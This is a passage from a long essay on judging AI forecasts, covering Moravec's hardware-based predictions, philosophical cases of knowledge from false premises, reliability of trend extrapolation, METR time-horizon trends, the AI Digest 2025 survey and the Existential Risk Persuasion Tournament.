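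Shulman replied that computing power was the right thing to measure. It had grown by many orders of magnitude while the amount of human labour in AI had grown by only a few, and it accounted for more of the progress on plausible ways of dividing the credit. He conceded that AI was years behind Moravec's dates, but thought the boom depended heavily on computing power, at about the level Moravec had indicated. Gwern argued that Moravec had treated cheap hardware as the point at which serious research could begin, so his forecast included some delay afterwards. Gwern had already written, in a comment quoted in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, that even the dates were "more or less correct" on the theory of Moravec and a few others.

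Christiano objected to the post's title, which says that the trick never works. He argued that a critic has to compare a forecasting method with another method to show that it fails, and that forecasts like Moravec's seemed to have done well compared with the alternatives. This is a fair complaint, though a forecaster can also do better than others by luck.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, defended Yudkowsky's point about algorithms. She wrote that holding labour constant does not hold algorithms constant, because researchers keep discovering things. She asked whether the search method of older chess programs could match AlphaGo with a reasonable amount of extra computing, or whether a simple scripted chatbot could ever compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu, another commenter, answered that each algorithm stops improving after a certain amount of computation, and that the main benefit of a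 new one is to let performance keep rising.

Christiano drew some evidence from chess by comparing Fritz, the program that won the world computer championship in 1995, with a much later program. Someone with the later software could have won in 1995 with about one-fiftieth of the spending on computing, while someone with modern hardware could have won for far less than a thousandth of the cost. By that measure hardware mattered more. But if the target is the 2015 standard of play, software matters far more, because the old programs would hardly reach it even with more computation. Human-level AI is more like the 2015 target, since no program from 1988 could have reached it on any affordable machine.

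Both sides could therefore accept that Moravec needed better algorithms as well as better hardware. They disagree about whether he could count on researchers finding those algorithms. If cheap computing reliably leads researchers to algorithms that use it well, then AI would have advanced at about the same time in most cases where events had gone slightly differently, and his forecast was fairly safe. If the important algorithms came from discoveries that might easily have taken another twenty years, his forecast needed luck to come true.

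Moravec had given some reasons to expect the algorithms to arrive. In his 1974 plan, researchers would evolve them on the growing computer itself. By the 1990s he could also cite experience. Robots had made little progress while researchers were limited to a million instructions a second, but they began to drive long distances fast in the middle of the decade, when expensive workstations reached a hundred times that speed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued more generally that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware.

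That is good evidence that computing power was holding the field back, though Yudkowsky lets his character use little of it. It is weaker evidence that machines become as capable as people once they match the brain's computing power, and Yudkowsky's objection is strongest on this point. One commenter, p.b., thought it was reasonable to treat computing power as the main ingredient by 2021, after simple algorithms had spent ten years taking over one human skill after another, but perhaps not in 1988. If so, Moravec succeeded partly by holding a view before the evidence for it was available.

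### False premises that do no harm

One question on the list for Moravec, suggested by the AI model GPT-5.5 Pro, is which part of his forecast was genuinely right and which was accidentally right. According to Huxiu, Moravec admitted that he had expected advanced AI to consist of separate modules whose functions people had coded. He had not expected neural networks, which learn their abilities from data, to pass for human so quickly. He was therefore wrong about the mechanism, as Hsu was about Go.

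Philosophers have studied arguments that contain a false premise but still seem to give knowledge. Klein's remembered appointment is one case, and Ted Warfield's 2005 paper *Knowledge From Falsehood* describes another. A speaker counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. There are only 52, because someone changed seats and he counted that person twice. He still seems to know that he has enough handouts.

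Some philosophers accept Warfield's view that knowledge can come from a falsehood. Others say that the speaker really relies on something true, such as that there are about 53 people in the room. Someone judging forecasts doesn't need to settle this, because both views suggest the same test, which is to replace the false premise with the nearest truth and check whether the conclusion still follows. With 52 people in the room, it follows easily. In Clara's case, the nearest truth is that growth was 10.7 times a year, and her conclusion does not follow from that.

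Moravec's forecast passes this test because he didn't use his belief about hand-coded programs to calculate a date. His calculation would have been the same if he had expected neural networks. Hsu's forecast fails because it relied entirely on brute force.

Moravec's first estimate of the brain's computing power falls between these cases. Replacing it with his later one moves the date by five years, so the calculation no longer supports "by 2030" but still supports "between 2020 and 2040". A forecaster who claims less can make larger mistakes and still be right, like the speaker with 47 or 48 spare handouts. But as Eliezer's remark about wide ranges implies, a bad method is also more likely to be right with a twenty-year range than with a five-year one.

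A false premise can also be harmless when the forecaster has another reason for the same conclusion. In Gettier's second case, Smith wrongly believes that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. If Smith had also received a postcard from Brown in Barcelona that morning, he would know that his conclusion was true despite his mistake about the Ford.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky is confident, for several reasons, that someone could build a mind with less computation than the brain uses. One is that chips run sequential steps much faster than neurons, so they can replace work that the brain has to do in parallel. Another is that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the laws of thermodynamics allow. In the comments, Jacob Cannell disputes the efficiency figure, arguing that cells copy DNA at close to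 the physical limit and that brains are near it too. If he is right, the argument from speed is unaffected, and Yudkowsky could still be justified in his conclusion.

Extra methods of estimation help only if they do not share the same mistake. Moravec's two later estimates of the brain's power, one by neuron count and one by volume, both started from the retina, so an error about the retina would affect both. His 1974 estimate, which counted switching operations in the brain, did not depend on the retina, but it was ten times lower than the figure in *Mind Children* and a hundred times lower than the one in *Robot*.

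He offered a more independent argument in the Robot Books interview. Fifty years earlier, he said, the most complex machines had behaved more simply than bacteria, and they were now approaching the simplest vertebrates. Evolution had taken over 500 million years to make the same progress, so technology was moving about ten million times as fast. Evolution then took a few hundred million more years to reach humans, so technology would take a few decades at the same relative speed. This argument does not require an estimate of the brain's operations per second, but it depends on judging that a certain robot behaves like a certain animal and assuming that the pace will hold.

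Both arguments point to roughly the second quarter of this century, but neither is accurate enough to pick out a single year. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, Moravec will have had fair reasons to expect it in about that period, but he will have been lucky to get the year right.

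## Deciding when a trend extrapolation earns its success

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by extending a measured past rate of change, as Moravec did when he dated human-level AI by extending the falling price of computing. A forecaster can notice that something has doubled every year, predict that it will double again, and be right without knowing why. Her success need not be luck. If the method works for most trends and in most years, her belief is safe in Pritchard's sense, meaning that it could not easily have been false, and she has a good reason for it even though she has no theory. To judge her success, we therefore need to know how reliable extrapolation is and whether her trend was of a kind that people can safely extend.

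### Models with and without causes

A causal model states what drives a change, while a non-causal model only describes the pattern. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared models of both kinds for the cost of a technology. In their general version of Moore's law, the cost y falls exponentially with time t:

y = B e^(−mt),

where B and m are constants. The law treats progress as inexorable, whatever anybody does. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, makes the cost depend on x, the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

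y = B x^(−w).

A common explanation is that people get better at making a thing by making it.

The two laws often give the same forecast. Devendra Sahal had pointed out that if total production also grows exponentially, at a rate g, then Wright's law follows from Moore's with w = m/g. Suppose a product's cost halves every five years while total production doubles every two and a half. Then w is 0.5, and each doubling of production cuts the cost by 29 per cent. Over ten years production grows 16-fold, and both laws predict the cost will fall to a quarter of its starting level. But if a long recession lets production double only once in those ten years, Moore's law still predicts a quarter, while Wright's law predicts 71 per cent.

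Anyone who extends a curve through time is assuming, usually without writing it down, that whatever drives the curve will keep growing as before. Moravec's forecasts of the 1970s failed because that assumption stopped holding when governments cut spending. A causal model lets its user predict when a trend should break, but it also gives her more chances to go wrong, because she has to identify the cause and then forecast that too.

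### Which regularities support a projection

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that only some patterns support predictions about new cases. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, other pieces probably will too, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to think the next man is. Goodman also invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence fits two generalisations that give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date.

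Curves raise the same problem. A series that has doubled every seven months up to 2023 fits the rule "doubles every seven months" and the rule "doubles every seven months until the end of 2023 and every four months after that" equally well. Hardly anyone in 2023 would have chosen the second rule, though it would have been much more accurate for one important measure of AI.

Goodman argued that people may trust the terms they have often used in past projections. Forecasters can be stricter and check how past projections turned out. Nagy and colleagues assume that the costs of all technologies come from the same kind of process, with different constants for each. If so, a forecaster with a short record for one technology can use the records of the others to estimate how large her error is likely to be. This gives her a reason to extend a trend without a theory of its cause.

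### Exponentials and curves that level off

Many things that grow exponentially at first later follow a logistic curve, which slows at a halfway point and flattens towards a ceiling L:

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))).

Here t₀ is the date of the halfway point and k is the early growth rate. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential L e^(k(t − t₀)). When the logistic curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11 per cent higher, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high. Getting from the first point to the second takes a little over three early doubling times, or about 22 months if the early doubling time is seven months. A forecaster can therefore see no sign in her data that her extrapolation will be double the true value in less than two years.

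METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not fit a logistic curve to its measurements, partly because small changes in data from only the left side of the curve produce wildly different ceilings. Evidence about a ceiling has to come from somewhere else. It is easy to find for a benchmark, a standard test with a top score of 100 per cent. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

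A critic who says that every exponential must end is right, but she deserves little credit unless she says when. The same claim was true of Moore's law in 1970, and that trend continued for decades.

### How extrapolation has done on the cost of technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested their models by hindcasting, fitting each model to the data available by an earlier year and then forecasting the costs that came later. The test covered 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Adding a plausible cause to a model does not always improve its forecasts. A model that combined the two laws fitted past data well but made large and inconsistent errors about the future, because it had matched the noise as well as the trend.

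Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between predicted and actual cost, and found that its square root grew by about 2.5 per cent for each year further ahead they forecast. Using data up to 2009, they predicted that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. So they expected to be wrong by a factor of about two after 11 years and about five after 21.

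The choice of technology mattered roughly ten times as much to forecast error as the choice of law. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. The database included only technologies with a consistent unit of measurement and at least ten years of unbroken cost and production records. Products that vanished quickly left no such record, so the errors may understate the risk of extrapolating a trend in a new technology.

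Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied a version of Moore's law to 53 technologies and treated it as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost moves by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shock. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest value, and not from the old trend line. In the simplest version, where the shocks are independent, the typical error τ years ahead is

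K √(τ + τ²/n),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and n is the number of years of data. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true average rate. With six years of data, uncertainty about the rate supplies about a fifth of the variance (the squared error) in a forecast 20 months ahead. In a forecast ten years ahead it supplies more than 60 per cent. Farmer and Lafond let the shocks be correlated, and if good years tend to follow good years, the errors are larger still.

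Experts have done worse than these simple models. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) used data from various past years to forecast the costs of six energy technologies, then compared the forecasts with actual 2019 costs. Forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws had medians closer to the actual costs than the experts' estimates did, and their ranges included the actual costs more often. Experts also tended to give narrower ranges for 2030. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. One of the researchers, Laura Diaz Anadon, cautions in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the test covered one period and a group of related technologies. The six results are therefore closer to one test than to six independent ones. Simple algorithms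 also beat individual forecasters in a tournament held in 2022.

Experts can still help if they are asked questions that show which past trends are relevant. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much it had to be customised for each site. They then took the rate of cost decline from the record of similar technologies. For three kinds of wind and solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent.

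Knowing the rate of learning is not enough to determine a forecast. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that defensible models gave materially different projections from the same rate, depending on how much they assumed experience in one region or with one design carried over to others.

On this evidence, extrapolation is reliable for a few years ahead, and a forecaster can estimate her likely error. If her forecast lands within that margin, its success is mostly earned. A forecaster who extends a curve for 20 years and names a single year is relying on luck for most of her precision.

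### The AI Digest survey for 2025

When forecasters write down why they chose a number, a judge can check the reasons behind a correct forecast. The website AI Digest ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes the design, and a later analysis by Epoch AI graded the answers. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

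OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, so people who answered late had better information. The table shows the best scores before o3.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
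| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Much of the accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast, which looks like the best of the five, was luck. Epoch AI reports that the median before the o3 announcement was about 30 per cent below the result and the median afterwards about 10 per cent above it. These must be percentage points, because AI Digest notes that o3's score of 24 per cent had already passed the earlier median. So the early group expected about 10 per cent and the late group about 50, and their errors cancelled in the combined median, as two errors did in Clara's forecast. If OpenAI had waited until February to announce o3, the median would have been near 10 per cent.

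The late group did reasonably well, but it started from a flattering 24 per cent that OpenAI had measured itself. Epoch AI's own tests of o3 gave at most 18.7 per cent. Some people had careful reasons for expecting a higher score. Epoch AI's analyst had thought 75 per cent was not unreasonable, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level. He later decided that those levels were a poor guide to what is hard for AI, and that he had made too much of o3.

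The accurate RE-Bench forecast had better reasons behind it. People who forecast a score near the median tended to rely on past rates of improvement, though they used different data and got different answers. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called the number a naive guess. A few people, apparently without checking, forecast scores above the maximum possible average of about 1.82 across the seven problems. The 1.13 result is less exact than it looks, because it came from testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and stronger models might have scored higher.

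The forecasters' prediction for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI found two main causes in their written rationales. Many stressed the test's difficulty and did not extend the trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. A third cause, which the forecasters could not have known about, was a wrong starting score. AI Digest had told them the best score was 35 per cent, but the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45 per cent for OpenAI's o1. If they had expected the same 27-point gain from 45 per cent, they would have predicted 72, so the wrong starting score may account for half the error.

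A wrong starting score may also explain the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents expected companies to optimise heavily for this test, and some argued that scores climb quickly to saturation once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were right and finds the overestimate slightly puzzling. But some forecasters started from o3's reported 71.7 per cent, which AI Digest did not count because o3 had five attempts at each problem. The best score it did count reached only 62 per cent in December 2024. Those forecasters therefore started about ten points too high, and the median forecast was seven points too high. Their reasoning may have been sound even though the evidence they started from was wrong.

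OSWorld is harder to judge because its tasks kept changing. A major update in July 2025 altered most of them. Some of the low forecasts came from people who thought the test required understanding images well, but models could do much of it by typing commands.

Many respondents also gave ranges that they were 80 per cent sure of. Across the five benchmarks, about 81 per cent of those ranges contained the result. That is very good calibration, but it covers only five questions whose answers were closely related. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58 per cent of the ranges contained the result. The median forecast was $16 billion a year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many people had extended growth of two to three times a year from an out-of-date figure of $4.7 billion. The correct starting figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have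 given only $19.2 billion. They correctly expected steep growth but underestimated it, as revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

In this survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected them later, so a good score is little help in predicting a person's date for AGI.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend in AI forecasting is now the growth of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR previously estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. In March 2025 it was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 20 November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

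Those dates are 20 months apart. At the old rate, the horizon should have multiplied by 2^(20/7), or about 7. The table adds two other rates, which ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated from METR's data in August 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

| Rate | Doubling time | Horizon implied for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's old trend | 7 months | 7 hours |
| Progress in 2024 only | 185 days | 10 hours |
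| Progress in early 2025 only | 135 days | 23 hours |
| METR's November 2026 figure | 3.6 months | 47 hours |

The old trend's prediction was too low by a factor of nearly four. Extending only the pace of early 2025 would have given a figure close to 27 hours, but that pace was estimated from a few months of data, and it was hard to know then whether it would last.

An extrapolation's starting point matters as much as its growth rate. Cotra explained on Planned Obsolescence that when she made her forecasts in January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case recent progress was faster. She started from the latest value, as one would under Farmer and Lafond's random walk model, and so avoided most of the error that had built up since March 2025.

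In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, and in March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. METR had changed the tasks, so it would be a mistake to judge her forecasts by the November figure of 27 hours, which makes the January one look excellent and the March one far too high.

The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Only 19 of the software tasks that Cotra cites were longer. February's 12-hour estimate had an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new set's tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models that reach 27 hours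 on these harder tasks might have reached 100 hours on a larger set of tasks like the old ones. Nagy and colleagues would have excluded a technology whose unit of measurement changed like this. Cotra's deadline is also still some weeks away.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons has held up better under checks than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would change if the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR hired stronger people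 for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test that.

The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models had passed through the easier range before March 2025, which probably made the earlier trend look faster than it should have. This makes the speed-up since then harder to dismiss.

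Another objection concerns what people conclude from the curve. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale with reports of how well AI does real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison relies on converting scores from a different index. METR states that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that horizons vary greatly between fields. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, though the newest models now come close to the standard. Correctly predicting the curve therefore does not show that AI can do a day's work in an ordinary job, and a forecaster should get credit for that claim only if the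 forecast included it and it came true.

### The shape of the curve and its rate

In March 2025, a person who predicted that time horizons would keep doubling every seven months was claiming that growth would stay exponential and that its rate would not change. METR had compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves for models from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. Growth has not levelled off since, so the prediction was more accurate on that point than forecasts of a plateau by now, but it was badly wrong about the rate.

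The shape may have been wrong too. Doubling times have fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024, 135 in early 2025 and about 110 now. A true exponential has a constant doubling time, so a forecaster who keeps missing in the same direction has reason to doubt the curve's shape as well as its slope. Growth may be faster than exponential, as the scenario *AI 2027* assumed in its use of time horizons, or it may have changed once from one exponential to a steeper one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* favours something like the second explanation, since several measures sped up at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. It adds that the change may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

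The causal account of that change also leads to a forecast. *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. It expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for success, made up a sizable share of spending on computation. The curve alone would not have suggested this. Growth has not slowed so far, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, but the forecast period runs to the end of 2027.

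Causal arguments about the same technique have also done worse than the plain trend. Ryan Greenblatt had thought a rapid increase in reinforcement learning might plausibly bring the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes, which was much closer to the 1 hour 40 minutes or so implied by the old trend.

Another long trend broke in early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed set of the company's own code before any further training. Their prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Someone who extended the old trend in January 2026 would have correctly predicted that the error would keep falling but underestimated the rate by a factor of about seven.

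How much a wrong rate matters depends on what the forecaster claimed. Starting from one hour in March 2025, the horizon needs about 7.4 doublings to reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. It gets there in mid-2029 if it doubles every seven months, and in mid-2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months. If the faster rate holds, both forecasters would be right that AI will reach month-long tasks this decade, but an employer or government that planned around the slower date would have two years less than it expected.

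## Judging a forecast that failed

Forecasts that relied on METR's seven-month doubling time failed because the rate changed, but many misses are harder to explain. A forecast can fail because an unlikely event happened, because an otherwise sound argument used a false number, or because the method did not suit the subject. A forecaster who was unlucky can keep the same approach, one who used a false number should correct it and recalculate, and one who used an unsuitable method should look for another. To tell these cases apart, a judge needs to see the reasoning and, preferably, several forecasts by the same people.

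### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, worked in teams through four stages. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Others later ran Cotra's biological anchors model using some figures from the tournament.

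The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result AI achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
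| MATH (mathematics contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions, from high school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So a general habit of doubting new technology does not explain the misses on AI.

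Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, and none that they beat trend extrapolation.

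The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that continued to change slowly. A forecast of no change would have been wrong about all four AI results in the table. It scored well overall because it suited most of the tournament's subjects, so its score is little help in deciding how to forecast AI.

### Were the superforecasters unlucky?

Something with a 2.3 per cent chance happens about once in 43 times, so the olympiad result alone does not prove that the superforecasters reasoned badly. The four results together are stronger evidence that they did. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about one in 500 by the experts'. They were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores at once. But the chance of all four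 still could not exceed the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters and 8.6 per cent for the experts. Depending on how closely the results were linked, they favour the experts' figures by a factor between about 4 and 65.

A judge can also ask whether the olympiad result nearly didn't happen. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, OpenAI's gold-level score came from a three-person team that had gambled on the competition only a few months earlier. If only OpenAI had succeeded, the superforecasters could fairly have said that their forecast was nearly right. But a Google system also reached gold that month, so the result did not depend on one team's gamble.

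Higher estimates were available before the tournament. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes a wager between Yudkowsky and Christiano on the same event, in which Yudkowsky put the probability at 16 per cent. He too thought gold was unlikely, but his figure was seven times the superforecasters'.

The best evidence that the forecasters could have done better comes from Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had been paying them since 2021 to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. They predicted 12.7 per cent on MATH for June 2022, and the score was 50.3. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much.

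He then assessed his reasons. He had listed possible sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and better ways of prompting them to reason step by step, and thought it easy to imagine a gain of 14 points. The gain was 18 points, mostly from sources on his list. He had forgotten that larger models also train on more data, and that the next record might come from a system with less specialised mathematical training than the previous record holder. Two questions are a small sample, but he made better forecasts than the tournament's participants with the same public information. He ranked himself above the tournament's AI experts, and the experts above its superforecasters.

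Part of the superforecasters' error came from an outdated score. At first they were 95 per cent sure that the MATH score in 2024 would be below 55 per cent. They had failed to predict Minerva, a model that raised the record from 7 to 50 per cent in July 2022, and some may not have heard of it when they answered. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but still gave the eventual result a probability of only 9.3 per cent. If the old score had been the whole problem, updating it would have removed most of the error.

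The forecasters also lacked some information that only people at a few companies had. One participant commented on Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The other forecasters cannot be blamed for not knowing it, but Steinhardt did not know it either.

### Whether base rates were the right guide

Superforecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency with which something has happened in similar cases. Hadshar, who worked with the institute, collected the reasons the teams wrote down. Most of these reasons concern dates for human-level AI, so they are only indirect evidence of how people thought about the olympiad, but they show which past cases the teams considered.

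Several teams pointed out that earlier predictions about AI had been too optimistic. One cited Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which turned out badly. Another contrasted people who extended the last year or two of progress with people who took "the long view" and remembered that optimists had kept overlooking AI's difficulties during its roughly 75-year history. Others argued that deep learning might need a fundamental breakthrough, or that progress might be in the steep part of an S-shaped curve.

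The premise about past optimism was true, since the Dartmouth organisers and Simon and Newell had all expected too much too soon. But they were enthusiasts predicting general intelligence, so their record is a reason to discount enthusiasts' dates for general intelligence. A question about a test score three years away should be compared with other questions about test scores, and the recent record on those suggested that forecasts were too low. One participant quoted Steinhardt's figures of 12.7 and 50.3 per cent as a warning not to underestimate progress. Another team wrote that machine learning had been reaching milestones faster than expected, and a third wrote that most of its own members might be drastically underestimating what was coming.

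In the superforecasters' defence, two benchmarks were arguably a small sample, and one team cited an argument that Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had been too optimistic about technology. This mixed evidence might well have kept a cautious forecaster below 50 per cent, but 2.3 per cent is much harder to justify. The argument about the S-shaped curve has the same weakness. One team correctly wrote that nobody can tell in advance where such a curve will bend, but that is a reason to spread probability widely over fast and slow progress, not to be almost sure of slow progress.

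Base rates gave good reason to doubt predictions of AGI within a few years. They did not justify such confident forecasts about mathematics scores, because the teams had more closely related past cases and gave them too little weight. The experts' average of 24.6 per cent was also too low, but their error is easier to attribute to bad luck.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose views about the distant future deserved more trust. Those views differed a great deal between the groups. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially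 changed the other's mind.

The institute compared each participant's accuracy with their views on long-term risks and found that every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant. So neither the superforecasters' poor forecasts about AI that year nor their good reputation proves whether they are right about extinction. But the test was weak. It pooled only 38 questions on several subjects, so the scores contained a lot of luck, which would hide any modest link.

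The organisers wanted to reward forecasts on these long-run questions before the answers came in, so they paid people for predicting what other participants would say. People who did this well gave lower estimates of risk. But superforecasters did better because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small group who talk often, so their scores may reflect familiarity more than insight. The next large set of answers is due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and AI experts 9 per cent, though only five of those experts answered.

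### The trend that would cost too much

A sound argument with a false number in it, like Cotra's, is easier to diagnose. Between 2018 and 2021 several people argued that progress in AI would soon become too expensive to continue. They started from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which reported in May 2018 that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold every year. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years but cautioned that past trends could not show how long.

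Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when the money would run out, using a doubling time of 3.5 months. Let c be the number of orders of magnitude by which computation grows each year, and p the number by which its price falls. The cost of the largest run then grows by c − p orders of magnitude a year, and

years left = log₁₀(most anyone would pay ÷ cost today) ÷ (c − p).

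Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $10 million and the most that anyone might pay at $200 billion, which was 1 per cent of American GDP and about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Spending could therefore grow 20,000-fold, or by 4.3 orders of magnitude. Compute was growing by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year and its price was falling by 0.08 to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, so the trend could continue for another 4.5 to 5.5 years. Carey got five to six years because he used the number of years per tenfold increase in compute (0.97) instead of the number of tenfold increases per year (1.03), but this error makes little difference. The trend would end sooner for a private company with a limit of $20 billion, and much cheaper chips could extend it to about ten years in all.

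The doubling time matters far more. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a later study of 118 AI systems found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022, and ten months for the largest systems since late 2015. The table shows the result of Carey's formula for each doubling time, counting from July 2018.

| Doubling time | A company reaches $20 billion | A government reaches $200 billion |
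|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months (Carey) | About 2022 | 2023 to 2024 |
| 5.7 months | 2024 to 2027 | 2026 to 2029 |
| 10 months | 2030 to 2048 | 2034 to 2057 |

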